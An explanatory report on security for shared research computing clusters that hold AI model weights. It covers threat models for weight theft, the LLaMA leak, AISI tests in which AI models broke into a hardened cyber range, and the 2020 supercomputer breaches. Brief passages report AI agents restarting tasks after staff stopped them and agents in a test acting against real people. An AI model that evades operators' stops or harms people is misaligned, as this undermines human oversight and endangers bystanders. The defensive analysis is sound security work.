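# Security of shared academic computing clusters that hold sensitive AI models

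## How a shared research cluster works

A computing cluster is a group of computers connected by a fast network so that many people can use them as one large machine. Universities and national research centres run clusters for calculations too big for a single computer, such as modelling the weather or training and running AI models. The AI work depends on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

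Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is a cluster of this kind. It has 5,448 GPUs, and the UK government funded it for open research, with AI safety among its priorities (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). Around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 people used it in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Other countries are building similar machines. RIKYU, a new cluster at the Japanese national research institute RIKEN, has 400 computers and 1,600 GPUs (RIKEN, 2026).

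A trained AI model is stored as a set of files. Most of their size comes from the model weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusted gradually until the model's output became useful. The program that runs a model is often short and public, while the weights contain nearly everything that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model on their own hardware without the developer's permission. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is very little data for a cluster, though a lot for a laptop.

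Some researchers use clusters to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. The testers give the model questions or tasks, record what it produces and score the results. On the cluster, this can be an ordinary job that loads the weights, runs the model and saves the output. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) write in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* that Isambard-AI must support the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models, on the same machine that gives academics open access.

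### The four zones

Clusters vary a great deal, which makes it hard for their operators to exchange information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a common vocabulary in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). The document divides a cluster into four zones according to what the machines in each one do.

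| Zone | What it contains | Who may normally enter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Registered users and administrators, after proving who they are |
| Management | The scheduler, configuration and log servers, the controls for all other machines | Administrators only |
| High-performance computing | Compute nodes and the fast network between them | Users, through the jobs that the scheduler starts for them |
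| Data storage | Shared file systems and archives | Users, but only to reach files that their accounts may open; administrators run the servers |

A node is one computer in the cluster. Users connect to a login node to prepare and submit work, which compute nodes then run. Of the four zones, only the access zone connects directly to outside networks.

Ordinary users never log in to the management zone, but everything they do depends on it. It contains the scheduler, the software that decides where and when each job runs, and users can only send it commands from elsewhere in the cluster. Administrators also have a management network for switching machines on or off and installing operating systems remotely. They enter by a separate route with extra checks. Alam and colleagues designed their route for about 20 administrators, who have separate accounts and a separate private network. No single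 administrator account gives access to every service.

Real clusters don't follow the scheme exactly. The Bristol team added a fifth zone for security monitoring and runs most of its access zone in a commercial cloud, away from the supercomputer.

### One job from login to results

Suppose a researcher wants to put a few thousand test questions to the 70-billion-weight model. They first need permission to use the cluster. On Isambard-AI, staff create a project with an end date and a fixed allowance of computer time, and appoint a principal investigator to lead it. The principal investigator invites the researchers, who cannot invite anyone else. Each researcher receives a separate account for every project they join.

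The researcher logs in with SSH, which lets them type commands on a distant computer over an encrypted connection. *Towards Experiment Execution in Support of Community Benchmark Workflows for HPC* (2025) describes SSH as the de facto way into US national and university clusters. Users commonly prove their identity with an SSH key, a file on their own computer. On Isambard-AI, the key also needs a certificate that expires. To get one, the researcher runs a small program on their laptop that opens a web page, where they sign in, usually with a university account. The user guide from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs Isambard-AI, shows a certificate that lasts just under 12 hours. The connection then passes through a machine used only as a relay and reaches a login node.

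Next, the researcher copies the model onto the cluster. Staff never do this for anyone, according to BriCS's *File Transfer*. The 140-gigabyte model is too big for the researcher's home directory, which has a limit of 100 gibibytes (about 107 gigabytes) under BriCS's *Storage spaces*. The project directory is a natural place for it. That directory has room for about 1,500 models of that size, and every member of the project can open the files in it.

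The researcher writes a short script that states which program to start, how many GPUs it needs and for how long. Each GPU on Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of its own memory, so this model needs at least two. The researcher submits the script to the scheduler, a widely used program called Slurm, which places the request in a queue with everyone else's. The researcher can then log out. When two GPUs come free, Slurm assigns them to the job together with 144 processor cores and about 230 gigabytes of ordinary memory. This is half of one compute node, and the other half remains available for other work. By the accounting in BriCS's *How Isambard works*, a six-hour job of this size would use three of the project's node-hours. People who work interactively, in a browser notebook or by typing commands on a compute node, also wait in the queue.

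Once the job starts, the compute node reads the model's files over the network from a parallel file system, which spreads data across many storage servers so that many nodes can read at the same time. Login nodes and compute nodes share the same directories, so users don't have to copy the files between them. The job loads the weights into GPU memory, runs the model on the questions and writes the answers to shared storage. Slurm then frees the GPUs for the next job in the queue.

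The researcher then copies the answers out of the cluster, a step known as egress, in the same way the model was copied in. Many clusters also have data transfer nodes, which are machines in the access zone dedicated to moving large files. BriCS keeps no backups, and when a project ends, it closes the project's storage and deletes what remains. Users therefore have good reason to regularly copy anything they value elsewhere.

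Some research systems restrict what data may leave much more tightly. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted research environments, which researchers use for medical records and similar data. These environments limit what may leave and keep a record that an auditor can check. The Bristol team is adapting one to run on Isambard-AI, separately from the ordinary service.

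### How a cluster differs from a company data centre

In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), Prout, Reuther and colleagues compare the clusters they run at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with ordinary company computing. Company users generally work for one employer under one set of rules and run a limited number of approved programs. Users of a research cluster often come from several organisations with different rules and goals.

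Users of high-performance computing (HPC) clusters also bring their own code. Prout and colleagues write that "every HPC user is a software developer", although software is not most people's main expertise. Users write scripts, modify other people's programs and run first drafts that nobody has checked for bugs or security flaws. At universities, new students start doing the same every autumn.

Standard security checklists fit shared clusters badly. *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) lists some US government controls that cluster operators consider unreasonable or inapplicable. These include accounting for all the software on the system, preventing users from installing software, and scanning for viruses when there is too much storage to scan. NIST has since adapted 60 of its controls to clusters, in guidance by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026).

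A large simulation or training run can take days and occupy hundreds of nodes, and an interruption destroys the work unless the program has saved checkpoints, copies of its state from which it can resume. An office server can restart overnight with few people noticing, but a cluster is always running somebody's job. BriCS's *Job scheduling* limits ordinary jobs to 24 hours, partly to share the machine fairly and partly so that staff can install security patches without killing work in progress. Longer jobs have to run in stages.

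A shared research cluster exists to be fast, so speed comes before almost everything else. A delay of a few milliseconds, which someone loading a web page wouldn't notice, can badly slow a job whose nodes constantly exchange data. Prout and colleagues report that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware, reduce performance by between 15 and 40 per cent. A site that has just spent its budget on processors will think hard before accepting a loss of that size. They add that many other protections don't slow the machine at all, so the conflict between security and performance is real but easy to overstate.

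A small staff does all of this work. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,800 current users on Isambard-AI, more than 100 for each member of the Bristol team. In the machine's first busy year, one user accumulated around a billion small files, several other projects had more than 100 million each, and the shared file system ran out of the entries it needs to keep track of files. Users have also begun to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their behalf. Some of these flooded the scheduler with queries or restarted tasks as soon as staff had stopped them. The users caused these problems unintentionally, while trying to get their work done on a machine they didn't fully understand.

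An AI company's own training cluster is similar in several of these respects, including long jobs and a demand for speed. But its users work for the company, which can train them, give them orders and dismiss them. A university has no such authority over a visiting researcher from another institution, except that it can close the researcher's account.

### Virtual machines and ordinary accounts

Commercial clouds also rent the same hardware to many unrelated customers, and usually separate them with virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system. Several can run on one physical computer, where a program called a hypervisor controls what memory, processors and network connections each may use. A customer can have full administrator powers inside their own virtual machine without having any over other customers' machines. The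 cloud company typically also gives each customer a private virtual network.

Many research clusters have no such layer. Users share one operating system on each node, and it checks whether an account may open a file. Every file has an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everybody else. On Isambard-AI, the default settings let members of a project read one another's home directories and keep members of other projects out. Each project also has a public directory that all users of the machine can read. The University of Cambridge's *RDS groups and permissions* describes the same kind of file permissions on its research storage.

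Guo and colleagues observe that these permissions, and the operating system that enforces them, are often the only boundary between one user and another. Security therefore depends heavily on who has administrator powers. On some clusters, someone who gains these powers on one compute node may have them on every machine in the computing zone.

How well accounts separate people also depends on the settings. By default, users can usually see which programs and jobs other people are running. Prout and colleagues still use ordinary accounts on their own systems, but they hide this information and give each compute node to only one user at a time. They also block most network connections between different users' programs, unless the users belong to a common project.

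Clusters do without virtual machines mainly for the sake of speed. Alam and colleagues say that Isambard-AI has to deliver the full performance of the bare hardware to programs that use thousands of GPUs, and that it cannot readily adopt the usual separation by virtual machine. The network is particularly hard to secure because nodes on a fast cluster network save time by reading and writing one another's memory directly. This bypasses the operating system and its usual controls on network traffic. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software for Slingshot, the network inside Isambard-AI, suits systems with a single tenant, meaning one user or project.

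Researchers are beginning to remove that obstacle. Friese and colleagues modified the Slingshot software so that each container can have its own isolated channel on the network, and they report minimal loss of speed. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. Containers are less separated than virtual machines because all the containers on a node share the core of one operating system. Cloud providers still run them in huge numbers, commonly with a program called Kubernetes. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a US research cluster that already uses Kubernetes across many sites.

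Watson and colleagues tested the modified network on Isambard-AI, using a group of nodes they took out of the normal queue. One of their two test cases was a service for users such as the AI Security Institute. The service keeps a model loaded, and many people send requests to that model at a single address instead of each running a copy in a separate job. They intend Kubernetes to supplement the cluster's existing service, and expect Slurm to keep scheduling the largest workloads.

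## What sensitive AI research puts on a cluster, and who might steal it

File permissions on a cluster work the same way for every model in a project directory, but the harm from a leak varies. Leaking a model that its developer has already published might harm nobody, while leaking another might be impossible to reverse. Security specialists distinguish a loss of confidentiality, in which someone without permission reads or copies a file, from a loss of integrity, in which someone without permission alters it. Which loss would do more harm varies among the files that AI safety researchers bring to a cluster.

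| Asset | Greater concern | Can a leak be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Integrity | There is nothing to undo |
| Weights lent under agreement | Confidentiality | No |
| Safeguard-removed models | Confidentiality | No, but it matters less if the original model is public |
| Biological design models and their restricted data | Confidentiality | No |
| Evaluation questions and answers | Both | Partly, by writing new questions |
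| Written results | Integrity; also confidentiality for dangerous details | Partly, if someone can fix the weakness they describe |

The US research organisation RAND (2024) left public models out of its study of how to protect weights. Once anyone can download a model, guarding particular copies from theft has no value. A shared copy on a cluster still needs protection from alteration, because many people may load it and a change could spoil all their results. Researchers can check for changes by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with one from the developer. If the two differ, they download the file again.

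Some developers lend unpublished weights to researchers who promise to keep them private. These weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The developer cannot recall or switch off a stolen copy. To avoid this problem, the developer can keep the weights and let researchers send requests to the model over a network. The cluster then holds only a login credential, which the developer can cancel.

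Researchers use safeguard-removed models because refusals get in the way of testing. A tester learns little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it declines to try. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. A leaked safeguard-removed version of a public model therefore saves a thief little more than the work of removing the safeguards. If the original model is unpublished, the thief gains its abilities and has no refusals to overcome. The developer also loses its other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning users, because these work only while it controls access.

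Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and can propose new ones. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a US research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants when it trained its public model Evo 2. A group that adds restricted data to such a model, perhaps to measure how much difference it makes, creates a model that nobody can download elsewhere. Its weights need at least as much protection as the restricted data, since they may retain what the model learned from it. The weights can also be fairly small, as the larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion of them, or about 80 gigabytes.

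Evaluation questions can lose their value if they leak onto the public internet. Developers may accidentally collect them as training data, and later models may then score well because they have seen the answers. Testers can write replacements, but this takes expert time and makes the new results no longer comparable with older ones. In its study of open models, AISI used only 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks so that it could compare those models with ones from earlier years. Preventing tampering matters just as much as preventing leaks, because someone who alters the answer key can make a dangerous model appear safe.

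Written results include the final report, the scores and the full record of what the model produced. A developer or government may rely on the scores when deciding whether to release a model, so an undetected change could do more damage than an early leak. The full records can be more dangerous than the report. If a model finds a previously unknown software flaw, its record may describe an attack that works until the software's maker fixes the flaw, and no equivalent fix exists for harmful biological instructions.

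Size affects how easily someone could steal these assets unnoticed. RAND assumes that the most advanced models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. The 140-gigabyte model in the earlier example is much smaller, and a set of evaluation answers could fit in an email.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. It published a paper about them but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people who download a file also pass it on to others. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but it could not remove the copies already on people's own machines. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the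 smallest model on a laptop.

By 2024, according to RAND, at least one leading model and perhaps two had leaked irretrievably. RAND cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's computers. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the company's model. Nobody has publicly identified the person who first posted LLaMA, but Meta had sent the files only to people it had approved.

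An access agreement binds only the people who sign it, so it doesn't cover anyone who downloads a leaked copy. It also doesn't prevent the signatories from copying the files. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 500 research groups each hold a copy, and each is careful enough to have only a one in 500 chance of leaking it, the probability of at least one leak is about 63 per cent, assuming the chances are independent.

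A shared cluster can give access to model weights to people whom the developer may never have considered. If one approved researcher copies the weights into a project directory, every member of the project can open them, as can some administrators. An agreement that names the machine and everyone with access would at least make this access visible. It would also establish who must report a leak, and people with a job or a research career to lose have some reason to comply. These benefits depend on the recipient's security being as good as the agreement assumes.

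In July 2023 Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, subject to a licence, so keeping the first LLaMA secret would have lost much of its value within five months. Meta could accept this because it was willing to publish a better model, but a developer would not publish a model it considered too dangerous to release.

### Who might attack a university

RAND based its study on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. The classes are points on a continuous scale, so a real group may fall between two of them.

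| Class | Typical attacker | Approximate upper limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups on ordinary operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million |
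| OC5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The report also describes 38 attack vectors, or ways of reaching the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls them meaningfully distinct. They range from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and entering the building. Some are specific to AI, such as imitating a model by collecting large numbers of its answers.

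RAND found evidence that attackers had used most of these vectors successfully against real systems. It included others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge, or because several experts knew of cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so the scores are informed judgements and are weak evidence of how often such attacks work in practice.

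Any university with computers on the internet should expect attacks from amateurs and opportunistic professionals. Criminal syndicates are also a realistic threat, since ransomware gangs have repeatedly attacked universities. State-backed groups are known to want academic research. In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with breaking into 144 American universities and 176 in other countries, partly on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2024 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, briefed the heads of leading British universities about foreign states targeting their research. An OC4 attack is therefore plausible for a cluster that holds something a state wants.

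A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states is harder to assess. Few university files would justify that effort, but unpublished weights from a leading AI company might. A university can reduce this risk by declining to hold such weights. If its cluster contains only public models, outsiders have more reason to steal computing time than files.

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each correspond to a class of attacker, so an operator has to decide which attackers it expects before choosing a level. RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies, and it assumes that its OC1 attacker, an amateur, starts with no access to the organisation. On a shared cluster, even an amateur might start with a valid account and permission to run programs. Isambard-AI has thousands of users, and any of them could be dishonest or have their account stolen. The attacker could also be an AI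 agent. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people.

### The falling cost of a skilled attack

RAND's classes are based on the assumption that a difficult attack requires skilled people and much of their time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this will remain true. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AI models can safely practise attacks. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

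AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, this one had no deliberate weakness for the models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately controlled parts of the network, for offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, and security software ran on the network's machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part and gave them no further guidance.

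Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes don't prove that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in 20, but even that rate would be ample for an attacker who can afford to try again.

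AI models' ability to attack networks has also improved quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That range was a weakly defended network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to attack it. Eight months later, two models could reliably defeat a much better-protected network.

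The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The network was small and had no real users. Automated security software was running, but no people or AI systems were there to notice an intrusion and respond. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Zorz adds that one built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

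AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. But it thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Zero Energy was a Windows company network, and research clusters generally run Linux, so the success rates do not transfer directly. A cluster has some protections that the range lacked, including staff who may notice unusual activity, but its thousands of legitimate accounts, years of accumulated software and users who run unchecked code would probably make parts of an attack easier.

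The costs are still hard to reconcile with RAND's table. The median of $168 is well within the $1,000 limit for an amateur, yet the models carried out original security research of a kind AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. That figure covers only model usage. It leaves out the cost of preparing an attack and, above all, of obtaining a model that will cooperate. For now, most would-be attackers cannot get the best closed models to do so. This obstacle would matter much less if a public model could do the same work, because its users can remove the safeguards themselves. A university should therefore be wary of assuming that only a large, well-funded group could mount a skilled attack on its cluster.

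### Whether secrecy matters when strong models are public

Anyone can now download models that are nearly as capable as the best closed ones, so it is reasonable to ask why a university should guard weights at all. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index for early 2026.

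Open models are somewhat further behind in hacking. In July 2026 AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model in its estimate was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

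These public models have weak safeguards against misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past these refusals.

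The objection is therefore sound for unmodified copies of public models. It also mostly holds for versions with their safeguards removed, provided the researchers have not added new abilities or restricted data. Strict controls on these files would take staff time and make research harder while denying an attacker very little. Stealing weights that a developer lent under an agreement can also gain an attacker little once public models have surpassed them, although the researchers are still bound by the agreement.

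It fails for unpublished models near the frontier, because a lag of a few months can hide a large difference in what a model can do. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, with the leading closed models of July 2026. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was being able to run any code the model chose. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed model did so for 20 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

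During those months, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. If a thief took a frontier model's weights from a university cluster, that period would end at once. The real gap may be wider than the published figures, because Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A university that tests models before release could be holding one of these unreleased models.

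A developer may also publish a weaker version of a model than the one it keeps. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working software attacks before releasing the weights. A copy that kept this ability would still need protection, even though the weaker version is public.

General indexes are even less informative about a biological model trained on restricted data. Such a model may be dangerous because of one narrow ability that no public model has, however well public models write code or answer questions. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag applies only to hacking. Public models also don't replace private evaluation questions or unpublished results, and their existence doesn't protect the integrity of any file.

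Where the lag does apply, it limits how long secrecy is useful. If public models continue to trail by three to seven months, weights that a university borrows for a year-long project may no longer be especially dangerous when the project ends. It would make sense for the agreement to set a date for the developer and the university to reconsider the controls. They would need to compare the model with public ones on the abilities that made it sensitive, since a general score could hide one in which public models still trail.

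## Stolen logins and the breaches they caused

An attacker with a researcher's login can enter a cluster without having to break in, and their activity may look like ordinary work in the logs. In May 2020, computing centres across Europe discovered that intruders had used stolen logins to move from one centre to the next. The centres closed their machines to users, some for little more than a week and one for about four months. In 2004, an intruder had used stolen passwords in much the same way at hundreds of sites.

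### How one key opens several clusters

SSH keys come in pairs. Users keep the private key and copy the public key to every machine they want to log in to. At login, the user's computer signs a message with the private key, and the cluster checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so nobody can intercept it there, and it is too long to guess. But it is stored as a file, and anyone who copies that file may be able to log in as its owner.

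A passphrase encrypts the private key, which makes a copy useless to a thief who doesn't know the passphrase. Davenport, a mathematician who led the University of Bath's response to the 2020 attack, points out in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* (2026) that the usual program for creating keys also accepts an empty passphrase. A cluster's administrators hold only the public key, so they can't tell whether the private key has a passphrase or which computers it is stored on.

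Researchers usually start on their own university's cluster and move up to regional and national ones. Heavy users collect accounts on as many machines as they can and often copy data directly between them, so it is convenient to leave a private key on one cluster for logging in to the next. SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, and many users store their account names in a settings file. Davenport describes these two files as just what an attacker would hope for. An intruder may find a key beside a list of the machines it opens.

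File permissions normally prevent one user from reading another's private key. An intruder who gains administrator powers (root on Linux) can read every key on the machine and use any that are unprotected, including those of users who have done nothing unusual and whose accounts had not been stolen.

### The closures of May 2020

On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh began dealing with a break-in on ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, and soon suspended access. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) write in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that the supplier, Cray/HPE, recognised signs of an attack because another site had warned it. According to Davenport, the warning came from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and reached Edinburgh through Cray's German and British offices. Edinburgh found that intruders had misused a small number of accounts, according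 to a statement in Paul's *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack* (2020).

The German state of Baden-Württemberg closed five systems in the same week: bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk, according to *IT security incident*, a notice from bwHPC, the service that coordinates them. The first two belong to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). BornCity's *Many super Computers in Europe down after hack* (2020) reported that KIT had told users by email that the intruders got in through stolen accounts.

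On 14 May the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich and the Swiss national centre, CSCS, also shut out external users. Jülich closed JURECA, JUWELS and JUDAC, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020). The next day HZDR, a research centre in Dresden, deleted all users' SSH keys from the affected systems and from its code-hosting service. HZDR's *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys* (2020) announced a one-week closure.

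Some machines kept running while users were locked out. LRZ's SuperMUC-NG continued to run jobs, although researchers couldn't collect the results, and CSCS kept producing forecasts for the Swiss weather service (CSCS, 2020).

| System | Closed to users | Access restored |
|---|---|---|
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May |
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | About 11 May | 22 May |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | By 27 May |
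| SuperMUC-NG, Munich | 14 May | Planned for early June, in the daytime only |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe | Mid-May | Mid-June, at first without SSH keys |
| magnitUDE, Duisburg-Essen | May | September, with restrictions at first |

*IT security* (2020), a leaflet from the University of Duisburg-Essen for its users, mentions the long closure of magnitUDE. The university inspected the whole system and strengthened its security before letting anyone back in.

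Davenport's account shows how little a centre might know when it makes these decisions. Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users, half of them students, and the university had no plan for a security incident on it. On 12 May staff learned that one of the accounts involved could reach Balena from elsewhere. They saw no sign that anyone had gained administrator powers, and that evening they blocked connections from Balena to other machines. The next afternoon they concluded that intruders had compromised Balena and took it offline. During the incident, the university's email system classified the team's messages about it as spam.

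When the Bath team reopened Balena on 22 May, it still didn't know how the intruders had gained administrator powers. It had tried to install a newer version of the operating system but ran into trouble with the file system, and it had no assurance that the newer version would fix the flaw. It updated the old version instead. Bath had a useful rule against putting sensitive data on the cluster. A university that accepts unpublished weights gives up that protection and would find it much harder to reopen without knowing the cause.

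### What the intruders did, and what remains uncertain

Most centres responded months after the break-ins, which Buchmüller (2020) dates to between November 2019 and March 2020 in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*. Buchmüller, who ran KIT's computing facility, also said the intruders had installed a backdoor on most of the systems. The backdoor gave ordinary accounts administrator powers, so the intruders could return through any login they had stolen.

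A second program erased the attackers' traces from the logs. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) describes copies of both programs that people in Germany, the UK, Spain and Switzerland had uploaded to a malware database. Another British centre found the same two programs after its own break-in and sent Bath a description.

Nobody has established how the intruders obtained their first logins, but once inside, they could collect more. In *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad*, Engström (2020) told users of Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), which had escaped the attacks, that the intruders recorded the credentials people used to connect from affected clusters to other systems. A passphrase gives little protection if the user types it on a machine that an intruder controls.

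Reports soon described the whole affair as an attempt to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computing power to earn digital money. The evidence came from the security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, which had investigated two incidents that "may or may not be correlated", as quoted by SecurityWeek. In one, the hijacked machines contacted a server used for mining. The other incident involved the backdoor and the log eraser. Cado Security linked the two because both involved logins from the same compromised machine at a university in Kraków.

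That link is plausible, but it doesn't show that mining was the purpose at every centre. In a statement in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), Edinburgh called reports of mining on ARCHER incorrect. Davenport suspects mining may have been camouflage. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, says that both mining and the theft of coronavirus research were unproven theories, and that a sudden rise in power use would have attracted attention.

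The centres did not confirm Cado Security's other inferences either. Its co-founder said that similar file names and network indicators suggested a single attacker might be responsible, and that the intruders appeared to have gained administrator powers through a Linux flaw published in 2019. In its own article, the company attributes the claim about the flaw to an anonymous forum commenter, who said only that it was "possibly" involved. Davenport believes the intruders used a flaw that was then unknown to anyone who could fix it, and says that researchers without access to classified information still don't know what it was. Some of the logins came through Chinese networks, but those networks had also been compromised, and Kranzlmüller saw no evidence that China was responsible.

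It is also unclear whether anyone took research data. Edinburgh found no evidence of harm to data, while Bath had no evidence either way. Kranzlmüller thought the research was an unlikely target because outsiders would struggle to use such specialised data and the researchers would publish their results anyway. Neither reason applies to unpublished model weights. An intruder who entered in March would have had weeks to find and copy them before the centres closed.

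### What users had to change

Edinburgh reset every user's password and SSH key, and from then on required both at each login. Administrators also changed their own credentials, restored the local file systems to their state before the break-in and scanned the others for altered files. This made a lot of work for users. Simpson and colleagues report that routine account requests that users handled through the website rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, then fell to 1,633 in June.

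LRZ also required new passwords and keys, and planned to open only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. so that staff could watch the system more closely. Bath required a new university password from anyone who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May. Even centres that had found no intrusion took precautions. The Flemish Supercomputer Center (VSC) announced in *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) that it would revoke every key uploaded before that date.

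Some centres chose opposite login rules. When KIT reopened its clusters, it banned SSH keys and let people use passwords. In Göttingen, GWDG announced in its *Information* (2020) that users would need keys instead of passwords. Each rule removed one kind of credential that an intruder might have collected but left the other in use. GWDG reduced the remaining risk by asking users to remove any key whose private half had ever been stored outside their personal device.

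TU Dresden began requiring users outside the campus to connect first through its virtual private network, an encrypted link into the campus network. It also blocked SSH connections from its clusters to other centres. TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions* explains that the 2020 attack had spread through direct SSH access between centres.

### Stakkato, Kobalos and later intrusions

The earlier wave lasted from late 2003 to early 2005. The intruder, who used the name Stakkato, stole SSH passwords and used them to move between sites. NSC (2006) counted hundreds of victims, including CERN, MIT, Stanford, US military installations and most Swedish universities. According to the New York Times report *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* (2005), in two days of monitoring, investigators saw the intruder attack more than 100 sites and gain administrator access at over 50.

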